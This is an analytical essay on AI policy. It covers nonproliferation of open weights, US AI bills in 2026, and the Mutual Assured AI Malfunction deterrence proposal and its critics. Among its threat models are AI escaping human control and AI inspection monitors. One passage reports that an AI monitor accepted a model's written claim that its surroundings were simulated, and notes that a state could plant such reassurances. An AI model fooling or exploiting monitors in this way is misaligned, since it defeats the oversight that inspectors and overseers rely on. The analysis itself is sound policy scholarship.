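Hendrycks and colleagues accept that societies should spread a technology widely if it mostly helps defenders. They argue that AI helps attackers more in two areas. In biology, an engineered virus copies itself while scientists are still working on a treatment, and many natural viruses have no cure. The fastest vaccine ever made, against COVID-19, took about eleven months from publication of the virus's genome to first authorization. In infrastructure, they point to "patch lag". Operators of power grids and water systems may leave known flaws unrepaired for years, because the equipment must run without interruption or because the company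 that wrote the software has closed.

Suppose attackers once needed 60 days to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack, and AI cuts this to one day. A browser that updates within a week was safe before and is now exposed for six days. A water plant that takes two years to update goes from 670 days of exposure to 729, a small change. A shortage of people who could attack the plant had protected it, and AI removes that shortage. The argument about infrastructure therefore depends more on AI giving attackers skill than on AI making them faster.

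Hendrycks and colleagues therefore conclude that governments should agree that nobody may publish the weights of a model that matches an expert virologist. They consider publishing such weights worse than a rival superpower stealing them, because China is much less likely than a terrorist group to release a plague. For the same reason, they would not try to make American companies fully secure against Chinese spies. That would require removing the Chinese nationals who make up over a tenth of the researchers at most of these companies, and they expect many of those researchers would take their skills abroad.

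The Action Fund has not asked Washington to adopt the red line. Its priorities don't mention open weights, perhaps because the fight over them lost SB 1047 so many supporters.

### The case for openness and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new tools slowly. They think the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. A model asked to write a polite email to a customer doesn't have the information needed to distinguish a business from a fraudster, but an email provider can see that the message went to a million strangers with a link to a fake bank website.

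Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that nonproliferation can last. It requires every capable developer in the world to cooperate, and their number grows as training gets cheaper. In the meantime, restrictions leave AI in the hands of a few companies, so one company's failure affects everybody. They prefer resilience, meaning defences that work whichever model the attacker used. Open models help because more people can study them and build protections. In cybersecurity, they note, automated tools for finding bugs have so far helped defenders more than attackers.

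Evidence from 2026 bears on both positions. When an OpenAI model broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network in December, it meant that anybody with access could buy a skilled attack for a few hundred dollars. A "normal" technology usually moves more slowly than that. But the network's owner could have paid the same price to find the same weaknesses first. For software that somebody maintains, this seems a strong reason to give defenders early and generous access. Early access does not help the water plant, whose operator may already know about the flaw and be unable to fix it, and it helps even less in biology, where there is nothing to patch.

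Nonproliferation is much less useful if it only briefly delays the spread of dangerous AI. In 2026, open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking ability by only about four months, and the strongest of them come from China, where American rules have no effect. A red line would have to include China to be of much use, and the Chinese government might agree to one because a pandemic would harm China too.

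Hendrycks and colleagues call nonproliferation temporary and want governments to use the time to harden infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor, on the other side of the debate, would spend money on the same things. It is odd that the Action Fund's federal list asks for neither. Both would reduce the damage whether or not the restrictions held, and neither would need China's consent or cost an American company a sale.

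### Where the bills stood in late 2026

The fund's clearest public commitments are one endorsement and one letter. For other bills that match its priorities, its news page records no position.

| Measure | The Action Fund's position | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447, S. 1705) | Endorsed in March 2026 | Passed by the House Foreign Affairs Committee; under consideration for the annual defence bill |
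| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792, H.R. 3460) | Supports such protections; no endorsement listed | In a Senate committee since May 2025, with no action by June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act, which includes CAISI | No endorsement listed | Discussion draft, published in June 2026 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | No endorsement listed | In a Senate committee |
| Federal override of state AI laws | Opposes replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones | No general override enacted |

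The Chip Security Act had the best prospects. Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, so sponsors of smaller measures try to attach them to it. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the 2027 bill. In November senators were considering adding three chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, and Rehman expected the final text in December. Mondaq's *2026 AI Policy and Semiconductor Outlook* reports that another chip measure, the AI OVERWATCH Act, had advanced in the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January with almost no opposition.

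CAISI's legal status was still unsettled. The Future of AI Innovation Act would create voluntary safety standards and shared AI testing sites, Modern Action reports. This falls short of the mandatory testing in the strategy paper. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, goes further. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* places CAISI in its opening part, on frontier AI, and defines "independent verification organizations" and "acceptable levels" of protection against catastrophic risk.

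The draft would also suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Preemption is when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override state laws so broadly.

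### The fight over state laws

Companies say they cannot follow fifty sets of rules. States adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing House Democrats. A single federal standard would be simpler, and it makes sense for Congress to set the rules where danger crosses state borders. The case against preempting state laws is that Congress might put little or nothing in their place.

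The first attempts to block state AI laws offered little in exchange. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on such laws from a budget bill, and supporters then tried to add one to the defence bill. After that failed, President Trump tried to use federal agencies instead, through an executive order in December 2025. WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation, found in June that the Commerce Department had not published the list of "onerous" state laws that other steps depended on, and that the Federal Trade Commission had not issued the policy statement the order required.

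Negotiations changed after AI models broke into real companies' systems over the summer. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, in exchange for overriding state laws.

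Two days after that report, the Action Fund and 19 other organizations wrote to the Senate's leaders in a letter published by ARI (2026). They asked for binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies, independent audits of advanced models, and a federal minimum that states may exceed. They called American AI labs "global leaders in innovation" but said the labs could not be trusted to set the safety rules. Encode and the Secure AI Project also signed, so the Action Fund was again working with former colleagues and allies from the California campaign. The letter's language is closer to the 2023 extinction statement than to anything on the fund's own website, since it warns of "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" and does not mention China.

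A senator could grant two of the three requests, binding standards and audits, and still insist on overriding state laws, because the companies want that in return. The letter rules out giving up strong state laws for weaker federal ones, but it does not address a federal standard stronger than California's SB 53, which does not require audits and lets companies write their own safety frameworks. A federal power to block dangerous models would be worth much more than that law. Safety groups could reasonably accept the trade if the federal rules were binding from the start, and refuse it if Congress suspended state laws first and left an agency to write the standards later.

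The political pressure has moved in the fund's direction. By October, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, considered preemption without an equivalent federal standard untenable because voters overwhelmingly wanted regulation. The November midterms strengthened the Democrats. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* for the libertarian Cato Institute, also saw an appetite for strict rules in the Congress that meets in January 2027, but pointed out that any bill must survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. A strict law would therefore need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

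## Deterring rival states: the threat to sabotage AI projects

Congress can regulate American AI developers but not Chinese ones. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that rival governments deter one another from trying to dominate the world through AI by threatening to sabotage any project with that aim. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper also proposes the chip controls and industrial policy that the Action Fund has promoted in Washington.

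### The threats, and three strategies they reject

Hendrycks and colleagues see three threats on the way to superintelligence. A rival state could use it to gain a strategic monopoly, rogue actors such as terrorists could use AI to help with cyberattacks and engineered viruses, and people could lose control of the AI. They focus most on rival states, and write that a country with the only superintelligence might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs".

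Three of the four sources of risk in CAIS's 2023 paper (malicious use, the AI race and rogue AIs) correspond roughly to these threats. The fourth, organizational risks, no longer has its own heading. A careless developer now matters mainly because someone could steal its model or its system could escape.

Hendrycks and colleagues think powerful AI helps attackers more than defenders in biology and infrastructure. If they are right, the government can't safely leave AI alone, as some people want, with no mandatory tests, no limits on chip exports and no restrictions on publishing model weights.

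They also reject a voluntary moratorium, in which countries would stop AI development once tests found a dangerous ability such as hacking. Armed forces want those abilities, and without a way to check, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue itself. This argument is against unenforced promises, and it leaves room for an agreement with inspections, like the one CAIS's Team Human campaign has demanded since October 2026.

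In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" that would concentrate American money and talent on building advanced AI first. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that satellites would spot such a site and that China would not simply wait for the result, so the project could provoke an attack. They treat a joint international laboratory, the "CERN for AI", as a variant of the same strategy, although Hendrycks had suggested one in 2023.

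### Intelligence recursion

The fear of a sudden monopoly rests on the possibility of an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors, and the successors do the same. Companies already use AI to assist their researchers, but a recursion would begin only when AI could do the research without them.

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Ten thousand copies of it would do as much work as a million researchers. They point out that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year, and they don't claim that research would go a million times faster. The lower figure makes sense because experiments take time and need chips. If a tenth of the work can't be sped up, research can go at most ten times faster, however many copies there are.

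A tenfold speedup could turn a short lead into a long one. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that any country will get far enough ahead to dominate, partly because China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote. But suppose an American project begins a recursion with that lead while China continues at the ordinary pace. After a year, the American project has made ten years' progress and China one, so the gap has grown from six months to nine and a half years. If China began its own recursion six months after the Americans, when it reached the same point, it would still be five years of progress behind.

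This calculation holds only while the tenfold pace lasts, and theft of model weights could invalidate it. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a model's weights if it wanted to.

AI companies take the idea of a recursion seriously. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and his CAIS colleague Khoja (2025) quote Sam Altman of OpenAI on doing a decade's research in a year or even a month. They also quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has written that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage.

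Other countries would have reason to fear an American recursion whether or not the United States kept control of the result. If it did, it could dictate terms to Russia, which would not be much reassured by a promise to use the technology peacefully. If it lost control, the escaped system would threaten Russia as much as anyone, and America's allies too. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), considers whether the United States could reassure China by building models that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. He thinks the United States might not want to limit itself that much.

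### The argument in four premises

The case for MAIM can be set out like this:

1. Rival states can detect a bid for a strategic monopoly before it succeeds.
2. They can disable the project at a cost they are able to bear.
3. They would rather bear that cost than let the project finish.
4. Every state that might make a bid knows this.

A state that makes a bid should therefore expect to lose its project, and if it weighs costs and benefits it won't try.

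Hendrycks and colleagues place the means of sabotage on an escalation ladder. The ladder starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and physical attacks on AI facilities to broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state can start with a low step and give its rival a chance to back down.

Wildeford and Delaney compare the scheme unfavorably with nuclear deterrence. They credit the nuclear peace to seven features: a clear red line, visible warning of an attack, certainty about who attacked, weapons that survive a first strike, retaliation that almost certainly succeeds, weapons that don't act on their own, and a shared understanding of all this. They think some of these features are missing in the case of AI and the rest are doubtful.

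Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are applying the wrong test, because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. They argue that a state would sabotage a project before it succeeded, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme, and that the risk of sabotage could deter a government even if nobody could prove who was behind it. This is a good answer to the objections about attribution and surviving a first strike. It doesn't resolve the objections about the red line, warning, the odds of success and shared understanding, and MAIM's premises depend on all four.

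### When the threat is enough

Even if all four premises are true, a government might still risk pursuing its AI project. Deterrence holds when the expected loss from rivals disabling the project exceeds the expected gain from its success.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the prize is worth 100 units and an owner loses 50 if its project is disabled. Once rivals detect a project, sabotage works 80% of the time. A project that nobody disables has a 50% chance of producing a superintelligence its owner controls, and otherwise produces nothing.

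| Chance of detection | Chance rivals disable the project | Expected loss | Expected gain | Is the state deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 36 | 14 | Yes |
| 70% | 56% | 28 | 22 | Yes |
| 50% | 40% | 20 | 30 | No |
| 30% | 24% | 12 | 38 | No |

The answer changes at a detection rate of 62.5%. Poor detection weakens deterrence because it both lowers the expected loss and raises the chance of success.

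Fear of losing control of AI makes a government easier to deter. If one in ten undisturbed projects escaped human control, and each escape lost its owner 200 units, the threat of sabotage would work with a detection rate of only about 47%. Convincing leaders that rogue AI is a real danger would therefore reduce the spying needed for deterrence.

The result depends more on how much a state loses when its project is disabled. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organization, who argue that a state that halts its program in response to the threat loses the program anyway, just as it would in an attack. On this view, only the losses an attack would cause beyond the program itself deter the state. If those losses are 10 units instead of 50, the threat fails even with perfect detection, because the expected loss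 is 8 and the expected gain is 10.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't really dispute this. They answer that MAIM is still useful against a state that races regardless, because the state must spend money protecting its project and may choose less alarming research methods. If it ignores every warning, its rivals at least learn what it intends. These benefits are real, but they amount to slowing the state's project, which achieves less than deterring it.

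A threat against non-AI targets would restore the missing penalty. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose founder has called for a moratorium on frontier AI, points out that this would replace denial (making the bid fail) with punishment (harming the state for trying). It adds that punishment carries a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

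*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) formally compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π, where I is the cost of striking, π the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal and D the damage if the enemy retaliates. With I at 1 and D at 1,000, the prize must exceed 112 when the strike is 90% likely to succeed and 9,010 when it is 10% likely. A government that holds back in a nuclear standoff survives, but in the model's AI race it is dominated if the leader succeeds and shares the ruin if the leader's system escapes. This danger gives a state a motive both to sabotage a rival and to race.

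### Could rivals see a bid coming?

Hendrycks and Khoja think a state could learn enough about a rival's AI project to threaten it with sabotage. Frontier AI requires billions of dollars of hardware, housed in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is also lax enough for a capable state to find out what goes on inside.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold is less confident. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, which CAIS funds and Hendrycks edits, he argues that chips, computing power and data centres are an incomplete guide to progress. New algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data can matter as much, and none of them shows up in a satellite photograph. He gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials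 in January 2025 even though they had strong reasons to watch Chinese AI closely.

States can also mistake a rival's ordinary activity for a bid for superintelligence. In another of Arnold's examples, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud computing service and Washington mistakes this for such a bid. These false alarms could easily outnumber the real discoveries. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any year that a rival is making a bid, that spies notice 90% of real bids, and that they mistake ordinary activity for a bid 5% of the time. An alarm would then be right only about 27% of the time (0.018 ÷ 0.067). Detecting more of the real bids would hardly change that figure. To raise it much, spies would have to reduce false alarms, which requires knowing what a data centre is doing.

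Outsiders can assess a large site, as Epoch AI did with Huawei's, but the scale of chip smuggling suggests that much hardware moves without the US government stopping it.

Training may also become harder to find. Wildeford and Delaney mention hidden facilities and methods that spread training across many places. Arnold adds that at least a dozen American companies develop frontier models, each with its own sites and staff, and that China's closed political system makes its companies harder to spy on.

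Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI-assisted inspections to help once development no longer needs such concentrated computing power. Arnold objects that nobody has built those tools, and that AI progress might pass the critical point before anyone does. A commenter defending the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggested that states could threaten anyone who started a large underground data centre, or could agree to keep their computing power in a few visible places. Either might work, but the second needs the kind of cooperation that MAIM was supposed to make unnecessary.

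The remaining worry about detection is speed. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence. Their critics say it could take days or weeks, and Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario in which the change takes minutes, hours or days. Detection would come too late to be useful if the change took only minutes. A rival with years to respond might catch up by ordinary means and not need sabotage.

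### Where is the red line?

Hendrycks proposes drawing the line at intelligence recursion, such as thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Critics doubt that anyone could tell when a project had crossed it. AI capabilities grow gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps each too small to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing.

The word "fully" could let a government keep people doing a tenth of the research indefinitely and say that no recursion had taken place. If AI did the other 90% at enormous speed while people worked at their usual pace, progress could still be ten times faster, which is the speedup in the paper's own example.

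MIRI instead argues that the line comes too late. An AI able to write software on its own is close to one able to do AI research, and a state that waits for the second has almost no time left to respond. Drawing the line earlier is also difficult because general improvements in a model also improve its research ability, and even its developers can't reliably predict what it will be able to do. Some abilities appear only after training, when engineers give the model better tools. A foreign government would have to rely on spies to judge all this.

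Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, which would show whether sabotage was justified. MIRI considers this circular, because a state can't threaten to punish violations it can't detect without inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can begin with what each state's spies can already find out, and inspections can come later. This resolves the circularity only if the spies can detect violations well enough at the start.

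Supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) have a stronger reply to the charge that its threshold for sabotage is vague. They argue that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a devastating cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how bad the attack would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test it. Courts similarly apply words like "reasonable" without defining them precisely. Delaney, who is more sceptical of MAIM overall, gives a similar example about Russian drones. No exact rule determines when NATO would shoot one down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would.

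These examples show that a state can be vague about its response, but in each of them both sides would know that something had happened, because the lights would go out or a drone would appear on radar. Automated research has no such obvious event, so a government might honestly believe it was nowhere near the line while its rival thought it had gone far past it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect talks between governments to narrow such differences, and early, mild sabotage to convey objections where talks have failed.

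MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where inspectors can count them. The world would then also wait longer for the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections might support earlier lines with wider safety margins. The two sides differ less on the principle than on how much AI development a deterrence regime should allow.

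### Could sabotage stop a project?

Mazarr, Rehman and Mueller argue that neither the United States nor China could strike the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think the problem is much smaller, since the most advanced work depends on a few enormous data centres and fragile chip supply chains. They may be assessing different tasks, since disabling the handful of sites that could host a recursion this year is easier than destroying everything a country would need to host one next year.

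MIRI expects sabotage to delay AI projects at best. Developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier saved version of a model, so they lose time but can continue. The computer worm Stuxnet, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In war games that MIRI's analyst had seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued at a slower pace. War games reflect their designers' assumptions, but this result agrees with the calculation above, in which minor setbacks don't deter states.

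A delay can still be worthwhile if the attacker uses the time. A commenter defending the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's essay counts stealing a model's weights as a kind of maiming, because it shrinks the gap that makes a monopoly possible. China has fewer chips, so theft would help it only if it had enough to make good use of the stolen weights.

It is uncertain how long projects will stay vulnerable. The AI Security Institute's tests in 2026 suggest that breaking into unguarded corporate networks is becoming cheap, but companies that fear attacks will also spend more on security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening them with missiles, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja say that protecting a project this thoroughly would take so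 much time and effort that the project would fall behind. They also hope that MAIM needs to last only some years, until states can move to a regime they can verify.

### Do leaders believe any of this?

Leaders will take great risks to stop a rival's superintelligence only if they expect it to arrive and to be decisive. Evidence from Beijing suggests that Chinese leaders do not expect this. Mazarr reports in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, by most accounts, Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. They reportedly view the competition as gradual and think the spread of AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than those in America to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

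China might also prefer to let the United States develop AGI first. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders could be content with this, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use. If so, sabotaging American projects would deprive China of the technology it hoped to copy.

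James Fearon, writing in the same volume, argues that even very advanced AI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons before they were launched, because nobody could rehearse the attack and the defender has many countermeasures, such as decoys and isolated computer systems. A state that kept its nuclear deterrent would have less to fear from a rival's superintelligence and less reason to risk a war over it. Erica Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, goes further and cites MAIM as an example of the hype about military AI.

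Mueller responds to arguments like Fearon's by saying that leaders act on what they believe, so fear of losing their deterrent could lead them to start a war even if the fear is unfounded. This makes it hard to evaluate MAIM by looking only at the technology.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't accept that governments will fail to notice the stakes. Intelligence agencies routinely spy on rival AI programmes, cyber commands routinely prepare attacks on them, and Chinese analysts are as capable of seeing the stakes as American ones. They add that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But a president or party leader may not order the attacks that an agency has prepared. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might fear the consequences of sabotaging an American AI project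 more than the project itself.

If leaders on both sides doubted that superintelligence was near, MAIM would fail as a theory, but neither side would be making a bid for superintelligence. The danger arises when only one side believes it is near, because that state then makes a bid that nobody is threatening to stop. Mazarr's account, in which American officials are confident of staying ahead and Chinese experts are untroubled by that, suggests how this could happen.

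Delaney has estimated the probability of each step in the argument, taking the United States as the leader. He gives a 70% chance that China comes to expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States backs down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. These figures are his personal judgements, but even a reader who thought each step 80% likely would put the combined chance at only about 51%.

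### A forecast or a recommendation?

The authors have presented MAIM as both a prediction and a policy. In their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they write that they expect it to become the default regime, but that the United States must make its position on rival projects clear for the arrangement to work. In their paper's questions and answers, they deny that they are advocating attacks. When Krovi endorsed the strategy for the CAIS Action Fund, he said that "policymakers must put this strategy into action", and the fund soon took the deterrence plan to the Trump administration.

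Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper blurred MAIM as a description with MAIM as a recommendation. A commenter defending the paper agreed that it could have been clearer, and separated the two. The description is that large AI projects are vulnerable and that states have reason to exploit this. The recommendation is that states should keep these projects vulnerable even when technology makes it easier to hide or protect them.

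The two claims need different evidence. In April 2025, MIRI reasonably asked of the description why, if states already have these incentives, nobody has seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. A supporter can answer that no recursion had begun. That is consistent with the theory, but it also means the theory had not yet been tested.

The recommendation has to be better than the alternatives. Delaney compares three outcomes: a war that MAIM sets off, a long joint slowdown that MAIM brings about, and an American race to superintelligence without interference. Which is best depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much one minds sharing the future with China. Someone who thinks superintelligence is nearly impossible to make safe without a long pause may accept some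 risk of war to get one, but someone who expects researchers to succeed quickly should not.

A government must choose between these views when deciding how well to protect its AI industry. Delaney concludes that a supporter of MAIM should want data centres far from cities and should not want the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see enough to stay calm. Two RAND proposals instead favour stronger protection. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each disperses and hardens its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry, along with ways to counter an adversary's new AI weapons.

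Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal also requires enough security to keep model weights from terrorists, though they do not propose shutting out Chinese spies completely. As AI gives ordinary criminals better tools for breaking in, the security needed to stop them will also keep out more spies.

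## Keeping mutual sabotage from escalating into war

A government that sabotages a nuclear-armed rival's AI project could start the war it hoped to avoid. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes measures to reduce this danger and keep MAIM stable. Lasting stability between nuclear powers usually means that neither side has an incentive to strike first, that leaders can manage crises and that arms races stay under control, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*. MAIM cannot fully remove the incentive to strike first, because it works only if each state is willing to attack the other's data centres before being attacked itself. At best, the measures can keep such attacks rare, small and easy to interpret.

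### The stabilizing measures

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make their escalation ladders clear to one another. A state that finds malicious code in a data centre would then recognize it as a warning about its AI project, not the start of a war. Delaney sketches a ladder of attacks China might make on the United States. It starts with cyberattacks and hired criminals who cut power or fibre cables, rises to missile strikes and the assassination of leading AI researchers, and ends with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across the country. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to get better at cyberattacks, so that they have an effective alternative to missiles.

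An escalation ladder does not restrain a terrorist group or a reckless regime, so MAIM also includes keeping large numbers of AI chips away from such actors. The chip tracking that the Action Fund lobbies for would serve this purpose too.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes putting large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people and provoke a milder response. But companies choose sites for their power supply and how quickly they can build there. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2, is in Memphis, a city of about 600,000 people.

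Governments would also separate threatening projects from ordinary services, so that nobody attacks a data centre used only to answer customers' questions. This is hard because the same machines can be used for both. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of China's largest AI sites and finds that Huawei's own documents describe its servers as suited to both training and running models.

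The rule against fortifying data centres follows the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. A country that could shoot down most of its rival's missiles might have felt free to attack, and the rival might have struck first to avoid that. A data centre deep under a mountain could cause a similar crisis, since its owner could finish a superintelligence there without fear of sabotage, and rivals would want to act before the data centre was complete.

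Satellites could check compliance with the missile treaty because radars and launch sites are large. They might also detect a bunker, since a big data centre has to get rid of its heat. They cannot detect better passwords and safer software, which a company needs to keep criminals out. A ban on bunkers is therefore much easier to enforce than a ban on cybersecurity. The United States withdrew from the missile treaty in 2002, so even an enforceable ban may not last.

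Inspections would show which projects are dangerous, but no government wants a rival's inspectors to read its best code. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest giving the job to an AI system, which would examine code and commands inside the data centre and report only whether the site was building a forbidden kind of model. Both sides would have to trust the system, and it would have to be hard to fool. An AI monitor accepted Claude Mythos 5's written belief that its surroundings were simulated, and a state that wanted to cheat could plant similar reassurances on purpose.

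The measures also include joint off-switches, similar to the "symmetric" off-switch that CAIS suggested in 2023. In one possible design, chips would run only while they received fresh codes from both governments, so either government could stop a project by withholding its code. If each code lasted a week and AI research ran at ten times its normal speed, a project could make ten more weeks' worth of progress after a rival objected. Codes that lasted an hour would prevent nearly all of this progress, but a broken network connection could then shut down a country's AI services. A government might also withhold its codes over a trade dispute. American legislators are not moving towards such a system, since the Chip Security Act rules out any requirement for a kill switch.

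*Superintelligence Strategy* expects the MAIM standoff to last only until states can verify what their rivals are doing. It accepts that humanity may eventually choose to attempt an intelligence recursion, but argues that this should happen in a controlled setting after long preparation, without competitive pressure to take risks.

They therefore expect the standoff to end in negotiation because of the threat of sabotage. But Wildeford and Delaney point out that opponents could accuse a president who negotiated under such a threat of giving in to blackmail.

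### Nuclear deterrence and MAIM side by side

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat would destroy | The attacker's cities and armed forces | A rival's AI project, and other targets only at the top of the ladder |
| When a state carries it out | After an attack | Before the rival finishes its project |
| What triggers it | Missile launches, which satellites and radar can see | A judgement about research inside a data centre |
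| Whether the victim can hit back | Yes, and this is what deters the attacker | Yes, and this may deter the saboteur |
| What a false alarm could cost | Millions of lives | A delayed project and perhaps a war |

The victim's ability to retaliate keeps the peace in nuclear deterrence but weakens MAIM, because a state that fears retaliation may not carry out the sabotage it has threatened. Mazarr argues that peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM would make first strikes a standing policy. Hendrycks and Khoja reject retaliation as the test for MAIM. They add that nuclear deterrence has survived even though its assumptions, such as rational leaders and arsenals that survive a first strike, have been strained in practice.

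Their answer does not consider that MAIM would operate alongside nuclear deterrence. The United States and China would keep their nuclear weapons while threatening each other's data centres, so a country that sabotaged the other would be betting that its victim would not escalate. A mistaken cyberattack also does far less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch, so leaders may act on weaker evidence, which could lead to more mistakes.

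### The pressure to strike early

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) evaluated MAIM for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In a later essay, Mazarr quotes their warning that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and that the risk of misperception would be great.

An example with invented figures shows how doubt can lead to an attack. Suppose a government suspects a rival of making a bid for superintelligence. It would lose 100 units if the bid succeeded and 20 if it sabotaged a harmless project. Sabotage would work 80% of the time today. In a month the government will know whether its suspicion is correct, but the rival will have moved the project into a bunker, where sabotage will work only 40% of the time.

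Let *p* be the probability that the suspicion is correct. Acting today has a loss of 20 whether or not the suspicion is correct, while waiting has an expected loss of 60*p*. Acting today is therefore better whenever *p* is above one in three, so the government can have a reason to attack even when its suspicion is probably wrong.

Without the bunker, sabotage would still work 80% of the time next month. The expected loss from waiting would then be 20*p*, which is never more than 20, so the government could reasonably wait for better evidence however worried it was. The rule against fortification is valuable mainly because it preserves the option to wait. If the bunker instead cut the later chance of success to 20%, the threshold for attacking would fall to one in four. An alarm that was right only 27% of the time, like the one in the earlier example of false alarms, would then justify an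 attack.

Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, describes a further step in which each side, expecting to be attacked once it looks close to superintelligence, may decide to attack first. This spiral is probably weaker than its nuclear equivalent. A nuclear first strike aims to destroy the weapons that would otherwise hit the attacker, but wrecking a rival's data centre leaves its hackers and missiles intact. The difference will shrink if AI systems come to do most of a state's hacking, because destroying a data centre would then also reduce the rival's ability to retaliate.

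Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence and say that MAIM's measures would reduce the danger. They are right that the motive to attack exists without MAIM. But a government can threaten sabotage on its own, whereas inspections and limits on fortification need its rival's cooperation. If states adopted only the threat, they would have plans for attack without the measures that make it safe to wait.

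### Blaming the wrong country

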